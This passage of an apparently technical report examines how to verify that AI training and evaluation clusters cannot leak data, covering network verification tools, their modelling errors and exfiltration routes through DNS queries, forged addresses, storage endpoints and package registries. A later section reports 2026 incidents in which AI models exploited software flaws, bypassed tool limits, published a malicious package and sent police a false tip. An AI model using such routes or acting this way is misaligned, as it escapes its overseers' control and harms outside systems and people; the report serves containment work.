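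In the third stage, Batfish spreads sets of headers along the edges of a graph until the sets stop changing, as described earlier. It stores each set as a binary decision diagram (BDD), a compact graph that represents the set as a logical function of header bits. To test whether a packet belongs to the set, a program starts at the top of the diagram, looks at one bit, follows the branch for 0 or 1, and repeats this until it reaches "true" or "false".

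A full tree for a 32-bit address would have about 4.3 billion endings. A BDD merges identical parts and leaves out bits that make no difference, so the block 10.20.0.0/16 needs sixteen tests, one for each fixed bit. "Everything except 10.20.0.0/16", which took sixteen separate patterns of 0, 1 and x, needs the same sixteen tests with "true" and "false" swapped. For a given order of bits, each set has exactly one BDD. The empty set is always the single node "false", so once the calculation finishes, checking that no packet gets out takes one comparison.

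Batfish represents the packet header with 261 variables, including the protocol number and the ICMP fields. It can therefore find a path that carries only ping messages, which Amazon's two customer tools cannot do. The variables describe an IPv4 header, so an empty result does not rule out a path over IPv6.

Address translation needs a BDD that relates two packets, the one that arrives and the one that leaves. Batfish adds 96 variables for the new addresses and ports. Suppose packets from 10.20.0.0/20 to 203.0.113.50 arrive at a NAT device whose public address is 192.0.2.7. Batfish then:

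1. intersects the arriving set with the NAT rule, which gives pairs of old and new packets;
2. erases the old packet from each pair;
3. renames the new packet's variables so that the next device can use them.

The result is the set of packets from 192.0.2.7 to 203.0.113.50. The extra variables can be reused after each translation, so the analysis can follow a packet through any number of NAT devices. Amazon's Network Access Analyzer cannot follow a packet from one NAT gateway directly into another.

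For firewalls that track connections, Batfish runs the analysis twice. The forward run finds every connection that could make the firewall let replies through. Batfish then adds shortcuts to the graph for those replies and runs the analysis in the other direction. This detects when an outside monitoring server can collect a training server's logs, even if the firewall blocks every connection that the training server tries to open. But this round-trip analysis misses packets that get out and never receive a reply, so an isolation check needs both a round-trip query from outside and a one-way query from the training servers.

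Operators often want a rule such as "all egress passes the firewall". Batfish checks such a rule with a waypoint query, which adds one bit to every packet. The bit starts at 0 and the firewall sets it to 1. If any packet at the exit still has a 0, some path goes around the firewall, perhaps over an old backup link from S to B. With two firewalls, Batfish can use two bits and look for packets that have 0 in both. Amazon's Reachability Analyzer is poorly suited to this case because it can exclude only one component at a time.

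### Explanations and hidden packets

To help an engineer find out why a check failed, the original Batfish gave one packet that violated it, which the solver picked more or less at random. The packet might have a source address that could never occur in that network, such as 1.1.1.1, and the output didn't show whether the address or the port caused the failure. The current version picks realistic packets where it can and lists the routes and ACL lines that each one encounters. It also shows a similar packet that passes the check. If a packet to port 443 can leave the cluster and an otherwise identical packet to port 80 cannot, the engineer knows to look for a rule about ports.

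Brown and colleagues found that users were also overwhelmed by violations they did not care about. For example, a query might fail because the nearest switch would drop packets that a host sent with a forged source address. Batfish therefore limits queries by default to likely starting points and addresses. For a query that checks whether all hosts can communicate, it leaves out the interfaces between routers and considers only source addresses that belong at each interface.

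Those defaults suit an engineer who wants services to work, but an attacker on a training server can forge addresses. The ACL in the SecGuru example permits the proxy at 10.20.32.10 to reach sixteen outside addresses. If nothing closer to the servers blocks forged packets, a training server can use 10.20.32.10 as its source address and send data out through the same rule. The replies would go to the proxy, but the data would already be outside. A query that considers only sources in 10.20.0.0/20 would miss these forged packets. Brown and colleagues note that security queries get different defaults from reachability queries. Whoever writes an isolation check should still set the sources, addresses and ports explicitly, and an auditor should read those settings along with the result.

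### When the model differs from the router

Everything after parsing depends on whether Batfish interprets the configuration as the real router would. Brown and colleagues found that most misinterpretations came from behaviour that vendors had never documented, such as what a router does when its configuration applies a route map that does not exist. They rarely found errors caused by small differences between software versions, which people commonly blame.

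In the three-device cluster, this could happen if somebody mistyped the route map's name on S. If S treats a missing route map as "accept everything", it accepts the default route and the training servers can reach the internet. If S treats it as "reject everything", the servers lose access to their storage but stay isolated. Batfish has to model whichever behaviour the vendor chose. It can also flag any reference to a route map that does not exist, which is simpler and, for an isolated cluster, safer than relying on the model.

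Two outside groups have found cases where Batfish reports no path although one exists, which is the kind of error that matters most here. *Metha* (Birkner, Brodmann et al., 2021) generated thousands of valid configurations, ran each in Batfish and on real Cisco or Juniper software, and compared the routing tables. In one of the paper's examples, a zone with critical systems is supposed to be unreachable from all other zones, but an engineer forgot the ACL for one of them. That zone's router also has a leftover command to announce a combined route for half of all addresses. Batfish wrongly treated the command as active and predicted that the router would discard traffic to those addresses. It therefore reported the critical zone as isolated when it was not.

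Their program found 29 errors in Batfish, all of which the developers confirmed. Five caused a crash, and the other 24 produced a wrong table without warning. One or two settings were enough to trigger each error, so a simple configuration reduces the risk but does not remove it.

In *Towards Accessible Model-Free Verification*, Krentsel, Ye and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Google, connected three Arista routers in a line. The configuration gave an interface its address one line before the command that makes it a routed interface. Real Arista software accepts this order, but Batfish ignored the address and reported that the middle router could not reach one of its neighbours.

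Errors can also go the other way. These are some that the two groups found, with their likely effect on an isolation check:

| Setting | What Batfish did | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Combined route for a large block | Discarded traffic that the router would forward | Hides a path |
| Address before the routed-interface command | Ignored the address | Hides a path |
| Limit on routes from a neighbour | Kept the connection after the neighbour exceeded the limit | Mostly false alarms |
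| Route marked "do not export" | Announced it to outside neighbours anyway | Mostly false alarms |
| Condition for announcing a default route | Announced it in too many cases | Mostly false alarms |

A tool that makes both kinds of mistake is not sound for verifying isolation. Batfish's developers may well have fixed these errors, but nobody knows how many others remain.

In 2025, Krentsel and colleagues also tried Batfish on 1,500 configurations from Google's production routers, and it could not parse any of them. For isolation, this is less risky than partial success, because the operator at least knows about the failure. On a six-router test network, Batfish did not recognize about 40 lines in each file of 62 to 82 lines. Many of these lines controlled things like fans and status lights, but some affected forwarding. An auditor could ask for the list of unrecognized lines and require the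 operator to explain why each is harmless. It would also help to check that Batfish finds a path that should exist, which would have exposed the Arista error at once.

### Testing the model

Since 2019, Batfish's developers have systematically looked for such errors. Network engineers build small emulated networks that run real router software, using both recommended settings and deliberate deviations from them. They record the routes and test packets from these labs and check every day that Batfish still predicts them. They can do the same with data from a customer's live network.

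Batfish also contains two separate programs for following packets. One calculates with BDDs, and the other traces a single packet at a time. The developers pick packets from the BDD results and trace them, then trace random packets and look for them in the BDD results. These comparisons have uncovered several errors in complicated features. However, both programs start from the same predicted forwarding tables, so comparing them would not reveal a route that the simulation had wrongly left out.

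Brown and colleagues say that their testing "does not guarantee that models match reality", but they judge that the testing works well because users seldom report modelling problems. This is reasonable evidence for an engineer who wants to avoid outages, because users notice when a service that Batfish predicted would be reachable doesn't work. Users may never find out when Batfish wrongly predicts that something is unreachable.

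Krentsel and colleagues propose replacing the model of routing with the vendors' own software. Their prototype runs that software in containers until the routes settle, then copies out the forwarding tables and passes them to Batfish's packet analysis. This covers any feature the software supports and reproduces many of its bugs, but it can't detect faults in switch chips. It also takes more computing power, about half a processor core and 1 GB of memory for each Arista router, though the group ran 1,000 devices on 17 machines. A copy of 30 of Google's routers, with millions of recorded routes, took 12 to 17 minutes to start and about three more to settle. *Aether* (2026), which combines AI agents with a simulated copy of a network, describes the general trade-off as one between fidelity and scale.

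AI coding agents may make it cheaper to build good models of routing. In experiments by Protogeros and colleagues, adding a routing feature to a small verification tool cost between $19 and $42. Each test checks that the model allows the routes a reference computes for one situation, and no others. For isolation, it matters more that the model allows the real routes, because a model that excludes them can hide a path. Protogeros and colleagues suggest finding gaps in the tests by deliberately altering part of the model. If no test result changes, the tests never exercised that part. They also think it may be better to build a small verifier for each network than to maintain one for everybody. An AI cluster with few types of switch would be a good candidate for its own verifier.

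The most direct evidence of whether a model is right comes from the live network. Alibaba's verification system, Hoyan, simulates the company's wide-area network every day and compares the result with the routes that its routers actually hold. *New Evolution of Hoyan* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that improved methods for tracing the differences exposed 16 previously unknown vendor-specific quirks. On an isolated cluster, any such difference would mean either that the model is wrong or that somebody has changed a switch without approval.

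### How large a network Batfish can handle

Published figures on Batfish's limits seem to conflict. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *S2*, cite a report that it could not handle 2,000 switches with 100 GB of memory, yet Brown and colleagues analysed 2,735 devices on a laptop. The failure comes from Lopes and Rybalchenko's 2019 paper on BGP simulation, which, according to Brown and colleagues, used the original version of Batfish. Wang and colleagues also ran their own tests with a recent version, giving it 15 processor cores and 100 GB:

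| Network | Switches | Routes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 2,000 | Not stated | Finished |
| Artificial | 3,125 | About 200 million | Ran out of memory |
| Real data centre | Over 16,000 | About 200 million | Ran out of memory |

The artificial network that failed had only 14% more switches than the largest one in Brown and colleagues' tests, but about 12 times as many routes. Memory use depends mainly on the number of routes, so a limit given in switches is of little use unless the number of routes is also given.

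None of these tests used an AI cluster, but OpenAI's description of its fabric allows a rough estimate. Connecting 131,072 GPUs with two tiers of 512-port switches takes 512 leaves and 256 spines on each of eight parallel networks, or 6,144 switches in total. The parallel networks meet only at the servers, so an operator can analyse each network of 768 switches separately. If such a network ran BGP, and every leaf kept a route through all 256 spines to each of the other 511 leaves, it would have about 67 million routes. Batfish handled 16 million routes on a laptop but could not handle 200 million on a server, so a machine with plenty of memory might be enough. OpenAI's newest fabrics need no route simulation because their tables are static. The front-end, storage and management networks, which contain most of the ordinary ways out of the cluster, should have far fewer routes.

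For larger networks, Wang and colleagues built S2, which spreads Batfish's work over several servers. Each server simulates some of the switches and keeps stand-ins for the rest, which pass messages to the servers simulating those switches. S2 also calculates routes for one group of addresses at a time and writes them to disk before starting the next group. It has to keep some addresses in the same group, because a router announces a combined route only if it has at least one of the smaller routes that the combined route covers.

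S2 verified the real data centre in 16 minutes, with at most 35 GB of memory on any server. Its developers changed only about 500 lines of Batfish, so S2 benefits from Batfish's future improvements but also has its modelling errors. S2 covers only IPv4, so the analysis left out the data centre's roughly 300 million IPv6 routes, which were more than half of the total, and some of the switches used only IPv6. An isolation claim based on such a run would need separate proof that traffic cannot leave the cluster over IPv6.

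Alibaba also built a distributed version of Hoyan. The original ran on one server and needed more than 30 minutes for the whole wide-area network. The distributed version is five times faster and can handle tens of thousands of routers.

Another way to save time is to recalculate only what a change affects. Batfish already does this for parsing, but in 2023 it still simulated all routes from scratch. Tools that work from forwarding tables have gone further, although *Flash* found that those available at the time could not keep up when many updates arrived at once. A recent system called Atlas recomputes only the affected paths. According to a summary on the website BestHub, it takes under 20 milliseconds on networks of up to 5,000 nodes, where an earlier tool needed 300 seconds. The summary gives the speedup as 1,500-fold, but its timings imply at least 15,000-fold, so the numbers need checking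 against the original research.

An isolated cluster rarely needs that speed. If its configuration changes several times a day, an operator can wait five minutes for each check. Even a check that finishes within milliseconds after a change can't replace one done beforehand, because a 100-gigabit link can carry 250 MB in 20 milliseconds.

### Every failure and every announcement

Even a fast simulation covers only one environment. Brown and colleagues' largest network has 40,126 links, so repeating the 201-second simulation with each link down in turn would take the laptop about 93 days. About 805 million pairs of links could also fail together, and outside networks can announce any combination of routes. Emulation has the same problem, and each run takes more computing resources.

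*Lightyear* (Tang, Beckett and colleagues, 2023) avoids it by checking each router and connection separately. In the three-device cluster, one check would confirm that S rejects every route from B except 10.30.0.0/16, and others would confirm that neither S nor L creates a route to the outside. If all the checks pass, L can never learn a route to the internet by BGP, whatever the provider announces and whichever links fail.

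Wang and colleagues consider it a weakness that Lightyear can prove only that a network never receives a certain route, not that wanted traffic arrives. For isolation, an operator needs the first kind of proof. That proof must still be combined with a check for static routes, which do not depend on announcements, and it assumes that the model matches how S interprets its route map. An operator could reasonably use local checks to cover all failures and announcements, and run Batfish on the normal state of the network to follow packets through its filters, firewalls and address translation.

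## Ways out through GPU fabrics, containers and permitted services

The tools described so far follow IP packets from one network interface to another. GPU servers also send non-IP traffic, and containers add a second network on top of the one these tools analyze. The operator may also have approved services that forward data to outside parties. Engineers set all of these up on purpose, so they don't look like mistakes in a route table.

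### InfiniBand partitions

InfiniBand has its own addresses and its own way of separating users. A program called the subnet manager finds every device on the fabric, gives each port a 16-bit address, computes the routes and writes a forwarding table into each switch.

The subnet manager also divides the fabric into partitions by writing a table of partition keys into each network card. A key has 16 bits. Fifteen of them identify the partition, and the last one records whether the port is a full or a limited member. The sender puts a key in each packet, and the receiving card drops the packet if the key doesn't match one of its own. Two limited members of a partition can't communicate. Ports a and b can therefore exchange packets only if:

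some key in a's table and some key in b's table have the same partition number, and at least one of the two is a full membership.

Suppose two teams share a cluster. The operator makes the storage servers full members of partition 5 and both teams' GPU servers limited members. Each team can reach the storage, but neither can reach the other's GPUs. Even if only team B has internet access, team A's weights can still get out if team B can read a file that team A wrote to storage.

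InfiniBand packets don't travel over the internet, so the fabric is rarely the exit unless it has a gateway to an Ethernet network. More often, it adds links to the closure C, the set of machines that might hold the protected data. Any machine in C with a front-end connection to the internet then completes the path out.

The partition settings can also fail in ways that a review of the settings file would miss. OpenSM, a widely used open-source subnet manager, puts every port in a default partition. If it can't read its partition file, it makes every port a full member of that partition, so every server can reach every other. This can happen even when the file's contents are correct, if its access permissions are wrong. An auditor should therefore check the keys in the network cards, much as Microsoft's RCDC checks the tables in the switches.

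Partition keys also don't restrict the packets that the subnet manager uses to configure the fabric. A separate 64-bit management key protects the fabric's settings, but a value of zero turns that protection off, and OpenSM defaults to zero. With the key at zero, an attacker with full control of one server might be able to rewrite the partition tables, so an isolation claim that relies on partitions should also cover the management key.

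### What a model of the fabric would need

Amazon's and Microsoft's customer tools don't model partition keys, and Batfish's packet variables describe an IPv4 header. The method of Kazemian and colleagues would work, because it treats a header as a string of bits whatever the protocol. Only the 16-bit destination address and the 16-bit partition key matter for basic InfiniBand forwarding, which gives about 4.3 billion combinations, compared with 2 × 10³¹ for the five IPv4 fields. A model would need:

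- each switch's forwarding table;
- the partition keys in every network card, and in any switch that also enforces them;
- every gateway or router that connects the fabric to something else;
- every machine that can act as a subnet manager.

Ordinary InfiniBand diagnostic programs can export most of this. The hard part is getting a complete list of what is plugged in.

A simpler model ignores every barrier and assumes that any machine on the fabric can send data to any other, so it can't miss a path within the fabric. On a cluster that one developer uses for one purpose, this assumption does little harm, since all the GPU servers belong to C anyway. On a fabric that a cloud provider shares among customers, it would put other customers' machines in C, and the check would always fail. Azure, for example, uses partition keys to keep its customers' InfiniBand traffic apart. A customer can read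 the keys on its own virtual machines but not the settings of Microsoft's switches. An auditor of a cluster on a shared fabric therefore needs evidence from the provider.

### Remote memory access over Ethernet

The common Ethernet alternative is RDMA over Converged Ethernet, or RoCE. The current version puts InfiniBand's transport messages inside ordinary UDP packets addressed to port 4791, so IP tools can follow them. A query that covers all UDP ports would include this traffic, but one limited to TCP would miss it. Operators separate users with virtual networks and ACLs, because RoCE networks generally don't use partition keys for this. The original version has no IP header and stays within a single Ethernet network, so an IP tool can't model it.

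RoCE traffic also bypasses the server's own firewall, because Linux filters packets in its kernel, the core of the operating system, and remote memory access bypasses the kernel. If a training server's firewall blocks all UDP traffic but the switches permit it, the server's network card can still send RoCE packets to another server on the fabric. A tool that models the firewall as a filter would miss this path. To be sound for isolation, a tool has to ignore host firewalls for this traffic and count only the filters in the switches and network cards.

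AWS offers a fabric called Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA), which uses Amazon's own transport protocol. Reachability Analyzer and Network Access Analyzer check only TCP and UDP, so they don't cover it. AWS does apply security groups to EFA traffic, though. AWS requires a group that permits all traffic among its members, and doesn't carry EFA traffic between VPCs. An auditor can therefore treat all the machines in one EFA security group as a single node, so that if one of them is in C, they all are.

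Most EFA interfaces also carry ordinary IP traffic. A new security group permits all outbound traffic by default, and an engineer who adds the rule that EFA needs may leave the default in place. EFA doesn't depend on the default rule, so the operator of a training cluster can delete it. Amazon's tools can check this outbound access because it uses ordinary TCP and UDP.

### Container networks

Kubernetes adds a network on top of the one the cloud or switches provide. It runs programs in pods, which are groups of one or more containers that share a network address. One server may run dozens of pods. Unless somebody writes a network policy, any pod can send packets to any other pod and to whatever the server itself can reach.

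A network policy selects pods by their labels and lists the traffic they may send or receive. If no outbound policy selects pod s, then s may send anything. Otherwise,

allowed(s) = R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ … ∪ Rₙ

where R₁ to Rₙ are the sets of traffic permitted by the n policies that select s. If the destination is also a pod, its inbound policies must permit the traffic too.

Because the policies combine as a union, their order is irrelevant and no standard policy can override another. If an engineer adds a policy that lets training pods reach any address while debugging a job, the strict policy no longer has any effect on them. A spelling mistake can also leave a pod unrestricted. If the strict policy selects pods with the label role=training and somebody starts a job with role=train, no policy selects that pod, so it may send anything. An operator can guard against this with a policy that selects every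 pod in the namespace (a named division of the cluster) and permits nothing, so that a mislabelled pod is cut off.

These rules are simple enough to check exactly. In 2020 Yifan Li and colleagues presented Kano, which stores a cluster's container policies as a matrix of bits, where a 1 means that the row's container may send to the column's. The matrix for 10,000 containers takes 12.5 MB. To check that two groups are isolated, a tool looks for a 1 where the rows of either group meet the columns of the other. IBM's open-source Network Config Analyzer works on sets of connections and can also list what a policy change would newly permit, as SecGuru does for ACLs. To cover relays, a tool can multiply the matrix by itself in Boolean arithmetic until it stops changing, which adds paths through other containers.

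Both tools work from the policies, and several things can make the real network more open than the policies:

- Kubernetes leaves enforcement to a separate network plug-in. Some plug-ins ignore policies, and Kubernetes accepts the policy anyway.
- A policy that denies everything is guaranteed to stop only TCP, UDP and SCTP, another transport protocol. What happens to ping messages depends on the plug-in.
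- A pod can always exchange traffic with the server it runs on, so that server is a possible relay.
- A pod that uses the server's own network address usually escapes the policies altogether.
- Policies normally apply only to a pod's main network interface. A training pod with direct access to the GPU fabric has another one.

An operator can list the pods in the last two groups with a simple search. Testing the plug-in is more useful than reading the configuration. Cyclonus, an open-source program, generates policies, sends probes between pods and compares the results with what the policies should allow. It has the same weakness as any test that sends packets, but it would quickly reveal a plug-in that enforces nothing.

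### Two networks in one

Many plug-ins connect pods with an overlay, a virtual network whose packets travel inside other packets. When a pod on one server sends a packet to a pod on another, the first server wraps it in a new packet with the servers' own addresses, and the second server unwraps it. With VXLAN, a common format, the outer packet uses UDP port 4789. A check of the physical network might prove that no TCP packet can travel between two servers, even though their pods exchange TCP packets inside the UDP ones. A tool that covers both layers has to treat each tunnel as a link and then apply the container policies to the inner packets.

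When a pod sends traffic out of the cluster, the server usually replaces the pod's private address with its own. The ACL in the SecGuru example lets the proxy at 10.20.32.10 reach sixteen outside addresses. If the proxy is a pod on a server with that address, and Kubernetes places a data-processing job on the same server, the ACL lets both reach those addresses because their traffic has the same source address. Only the container policy can allow the proxy and block the job. SecGuru would still report, correctly, that the ACL permits only what the contract allows.

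The operator can reserve the server for the proxy, so that the server's address again identifies a single program. An auditor could then check the scheduling rules that keep other pods off that server. Otherwise, verifying isolation requires a model that combines the ACL, the address translation and the container policies. The cloud tools described earlier analyze paths only as far as the server's or virtual machine's network interface.

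### The name server that filters do not cover

Almost every program needs the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns names into addresses. In a VPC, Amazon runs a DNS server called the Route 53 Resolver. According to AWS's *AmazonDNS concepts*, customers can't filter traffic to or from this server with network ACLs or security groups. AWS's *Security group rules* gives one of the server's addresses as "VPC+2", which in the VPC 10.20.0.0/16 is 10.20.0.2.

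In the running example, the training subnet's filter permits only TCP to port 443, and its route table has no default route. DNS queries normally use UDP port 53. A tool that applies the filter to every packet would report that a training server can't reach the resolver, but AWS delivers the query anyway. The tool's model of the network is then unsound, even though it represents every rule correctly.

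A model that includes the exception can still miss the way out, because the resolver can relay data to the internet without any packet from the training server going there. If the resolver doesn't have the answer to a query, it queries a DNS server that the domain's owner has chosen. The owner therefore sees the name in the query, and a compromised program can make up a name that contains secret data. Names can have up to 253 characters, so a few queries are enough to carry a secret of a couple of lines.

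Sending model weights out through DNS is slow but feasible. AWS limits each network interface to 1,024 DNS packets a second. If each query carried 150 bytes of data, one server would need about 75 days to send a terabyte, and a hundred servers would need about 18 hours. Anyone counting queries would notice that volume, but they would not notice a secret small enough to fit into three queries.

AWS recommends closing this path with DNS Firewall, which filters queries to the resolver by domain name. The operator lists the permitted names, blocks all others and attaches the rules to the VPC. AWS tells customers to confirm the attachment, since the rules have no effect on a VPC without it. An automated check should confirm it for every VPC in C. The check should also flag any entry that permits a whole domain where strangers can create their own names, such as a hosting company's.

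DNS Firewall inspects only the queries sent to Amazon's resolver. Queries to other DNS servers are ordinary packets, so the usual filters and reachability checks apply to them. The operator can also turn the resolver off for a VPC, but the servers in it then need another way to resolve names. If they use a DNS server inside the company that forwards queries to the internet, that server becomes the relay instead. Kubernetes clusters usually have such a server, and their network policies usually permit every pod to use it.

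AWS lists other traffic that security groups don't filter, including time synchronization, address assignment and instance metadata. The metadata service gives a program information about the server it runs on and can also supply temporary AWS credentials, which a compromised program could use to access a storage endpoint.

### Allowlists of names

Many outside services change their addresses often, so an allowlist of addresses soon goes out of date. AWS's *Restricting a VPC’s outbound traffic* recommends filtering by hostname in that case. This is sensible, but tools that analyze addresses can't determine which traffic a hostname filter will allow.

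Such a filter usually reads the site name that the client sends at the start of the connection. If the filter doesn't also check the destination address, a compromised server can send a permitted name while connecting to a different machine. Requiring the client to request each connection through a proxy is safer, because the proxy looks up the address itself. The auditor can then use a verification tool to prove that the training servers have no route out except through the proxy, and examine the proxy's list of permitted names separately.

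The tool will report that the proxy can reach every outside address on port 443. If the operator adds "proxy, TCP 443, any address" to the exceptions A, the check will pass but prove very little. A would be more informative if it listed the names and recorded, for each one, whether anyone outside the company can read what a client sends there. A person has to decide this. The names of large hosting and code-sharing sites should usually fail, because anybody can open an account on them.

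Package registries, from which programmers download software, can provide a way out if they also accept uploads. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The test environment had open internet access, so no allowlist was involved. But many companies put PyPI on their allowlists because their programs download from it, and anyone with an account can upload to it. Uploads go to a separate hostname, so an allowlist of exact download hostnames would have blocked the upload, while an entry for the whole domain would have let it through.

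A mirror inside the cluster keeps the training servers from contacting the public registry directly, but many mirrors fetch a package only when someone requests it. Such a mirror is a relay, because it sends the requested name to the registry. The operator can avoid this by filling the mirror in advance from an approved list and blocking its outbound traffic. Another machine then has to deliver the packages. Replies from the mirror flow back to that machine, so the closure also includes it, and the operator must show that it doesn't pass on what it receives.

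Telemetry is harder to restrict because its purpose is to send data out. Servers commonly send error reports, performance figures and licence checks to outside vendors, and an error report may contain whatever was in memory when a program failed. DNS filtering can confirm that the reports go to the right vendor, but a compromised program could send them to a different customer's account there. The practical solution is to send all reports to one collector inside the cluster, which forwards only fields with fixed formats. The isolation check models this collector as a relay and confirms that no other machine in the cluster can reach the vendor.

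### Storage in someone else's account

A storage endpoint is a private connection from a VPC to a cloud storage service such as Amazon's S3. The subnet needs no internet gateway to use it, so a reachability check that looks for paths to internet gateways will find none and pass.

However, S3 serves every AWS customer, and each customer's files sit in containers called buckets. The network path to the developer's own bucket is the same as the path to a stranger's. The endpoint policy can separate them, because it specifies who may use the endpoint and for which actions. According to AWS, the default policy "grants full access to the endpoint", so a compromised training server can copy a checkpoint into an outsider's bucket without opening a forbidden connection.

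An operator might restrict the credentials that the endpoint accepts, the buckets it serves, or both.

| Credentials | Bucket | If the policy requires the company's credentials | If the policy requires the company's buckets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's | Company's | Permitted | Permitted |
| Company's | Stranger's | Permitted | Blocked |
| Stranger's | Stranger's | Blocked | Blocked |
| Stranger's | Company's | Blocked | Permitted |

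Data leaves in the middle two rows. A rule on buckets blocks both, but a rule on credentials blocks only one, because a stranger can set up a bucket that accepts the company's credentials. The bucket rule should cover reads as well as writes, since a read request includes the file's name, and the bucket's owner can record that name even if no such file exists.

A solver can check this in the same way that Tiros checks a route. Let P be the policy as a formula over the person or program making the request, the action and the bucket. The endpoint is closed to outsiders if nothing satisfies

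P(requester, action, bucket) and owner(bucket) ≠ the company

Under the default policy, P is true for every request, so the solver would immediately find one that satisfies the formula. Amazon's Zelkova tool already translates access policies into formulas for an SMT solver, so this kind of check doesn't depend on new research. In practice the formula needs a few exceptions, because some AWS software updates come from buckets that Amazon owns.

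Neither proof is enough alone. The policy proof covers only one endpoint, and a training server might reach S3 through the proxy or through another endpoint with the default policy. So the network proof has to show that every route to the storage service goes through an endpoint whose policy has been checked. An auditor who receives only the network proof knows that the data takes an approved route, but not whose account receives it.

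### Access that the operator meant to give

Checks like these enforce a policy, so they don't help when the policy allows too much. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes a series of such cases. Claude exploited a basic software flaw on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should not have, reached data that required a token or a fee, and bypassed limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the hacking incidents it had reported in July and September.

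Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) adds that Claude had given the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. It reports that Anthropic decided to cut off internet access for all internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its safeguards and monitoring can stop such behaviour. Anthropic had already done this for some of its riskiest cybersecurity evaluations. In many of the cases, Claude's task had been ambiguous or impossible to complete.

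Anthropic implies that it gave Claude this access on purpose. A fetch tool exists to retrieve web pages, and someone had limited what this one could do. Anthropic also describes switching access off, whereas in July it described discovering access that should not have existed. Most likely, the connections were permitted and Claude misused them.

If so, a no-egress check would not have flagged them. Suppose the policy lets evaluation servers fetch pages from any website. The exceptions A then include TCP port 443 at every outside address, including the police website's, so E minus A is empty and the check correctly passes. A report on the size of A might still have been useful, because a reviewer who reads that a test can contact more than four billion addresses may ask whether it needs them all.

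At the network level, reading a page also looks the same as filling in a form, since both are encrypted traffic to port 443. A proxy that decrypts the traffic could refuse form submissions, which would probably have stopped the false tip. It would be a weaker defence against a model that exploits a flaw in a website, since some flaws can be exploited with an ordinary page request.

Other incidents in 2026 had different causes, and a reachability check would have been more useful in some than in others.

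| Incident | How the models reached the internet | Would a no-egress check have flagged it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, July | They exploited an unknown software flaw | Only if it assumed that an attacker could take over the flawed component |
| Anthropic's tests with an outside partner, reported in July | A misconfiguration had left a path open | Yes, if the policy in the check was "no internet" |
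| Tests by the UK AI Security Institute | The institute provided access | No |
| Anthropic's evaluations and internal use, reported in October | Anthropic had apparently provided access | No |

The July tests are the clearest case for verification. Anthropic wrote that careful validation of all internet access paths before the evaluations began would have helped reveal the problem sooner. But the company also blamed a misunderstanding with its partner, Irregular. If Irregular's engineers had written the check believing that internet access was intended, they would have included it in A, and the check would have passed. The two companies needed to agree on the invariant as well as run the tool.

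The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, stated that internet access was "a deliberate part" of its test configuration, in a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. Willison was surprised that the institute had run the agents with no network restrictions. Since it had also switched off the model developers' safeguards against hacking, the agents' attacks on real systems did not surprise him.

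Anthropic's review found sandbox misconfigurations but no case of a model breaking out of the sandbox tooling. The search was done by automated monitors, which may have missed something, but the result supports checking configurations before each run.

Cutting evaluations off from the internet also makes them easier to verify. A tool can check whether A is empty and whether any traffic gets out, but it can't determine whether Claude will behave well with access to four billion addresses. The check would have to include the server that runs the fetch tool, because a model in a closed sandbox could otherwise still send requests through it. The suspension applies to internal evaluations, but some of the cases came from internal use, where employees may need Claude to have web access. A will not be empty for those systems, and somebody still has to decide what belongs in it.

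## Faults below the configuration: switches, network cards and management networks

A cluster can leak if a switch, network card or cable behaves differently from its description in the model, even when the operator has settled which exceptions belong in A and a verification tool has correctly proved that the configuration lets nothing else out. *SwitchV* (Dak Albab, DiLorenzo and colleagues, 2022), a paper mostly from Google, cites data from Microsoft and Facebook to suggest that configuration checks may have reached diminishing returns, because faults in switch software and hardware now cause many network failures.

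Most of these failures are outages, which users report. According to *Model-Based Diagnosis* (2025), a typical fault report describes a lost connection between two hosts, and diagnosis starts from that report. A switch that lets a forbidden packet through doesn't interrupt any connection, so the operator of an isolated cluster has to search for this kind of fault.

### How a switch can lose a rule

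A rule passes through several programs before it affects any packet. In PINS, a switch software stack that Google tested, one program receives rules from the network's central controller, and others pass them down to the chip maker's driver, which writes them into tables in the chip. The stack and the software it builds on have more than 10 million lines of code, and a rule may reach one program but not the next. If an auditor receives forwarding tables from a tool like Microsoft's RCDC, it therefore matters where the tool read them, because a table read back from the chip rules out more errors than a copy held by the first program.

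The effect of a lost entry depends on what the entry did. In the SecGuru example, r₁ lets the proxy reach its package addresses, r₂ denies everything else from 10.20.0.0/18, the range that includes the training servers, and r₃ permits web traffic from 10.20.0.0/16. If the switch loses r₁ or r₃, somebody loses access and complains. Nobody notices the loss of r₂, because it lets every training server send TCP packets to port 443 anywhere without cutting off anyone's access.

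A rule can also be missing from the chip because its table is full. Google's specification for a switch states a minimum size for each table, and the switch must accept every valid entry up to that size. An operator can compare those sizes with the number of entries the cluster needs.

The operator can also write the ACL without any deny rule. The part of 10.20.0.0/16 outside 10.20.0.0/18 consists of two blocks, 10.20.64.0/18 and 10.20.128.0/17. An ACL that permits web traffic from those two blocks, keeps r₁ and drops the rest allows exactly the same packets as before, but a lost entry can only block traffic. This doesn't help if a memory fault widens an entry. The blocks 10.20.0.0/18 and 10.20.64.0/18 differ only in their eighteenth bit, so if the chip stops comparing that bit, the rule for the second block also permits web traffic from the training servers.

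### Test packets from a model

One way to find such faults is to calculate what the switch should do with a packet, send it that packet and compare the result with the calculation. Automatic Test Packet Generation (Zeng, Kazemian and colleagues, 2012) uses the header patterns described earlier to choose a small set of packets that together exercise every rule. About 4,000 packets covered all the rules in Stanford's backbone, and 54 were enough to cover every link. Sending the 4,000 packets ten times a second used less than 1% of the links' capacity, so an operator could run the test continuously on a live network.

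Dak Albab and colleagues test one switch at a time, before it goes into service. They describe the intended behaviour in P4, a programming language for packet processing, even if the switch itself can't run P4 programs. Their tool then does the following:

1. It loads table entries into the switch, usually copied from a production network.
2. For each entry, it asks an SMT solver for a packet that should match that entry and no entry of higher priority.
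3. It sends the packet through the switch and through a simulator that runs the P4 model.
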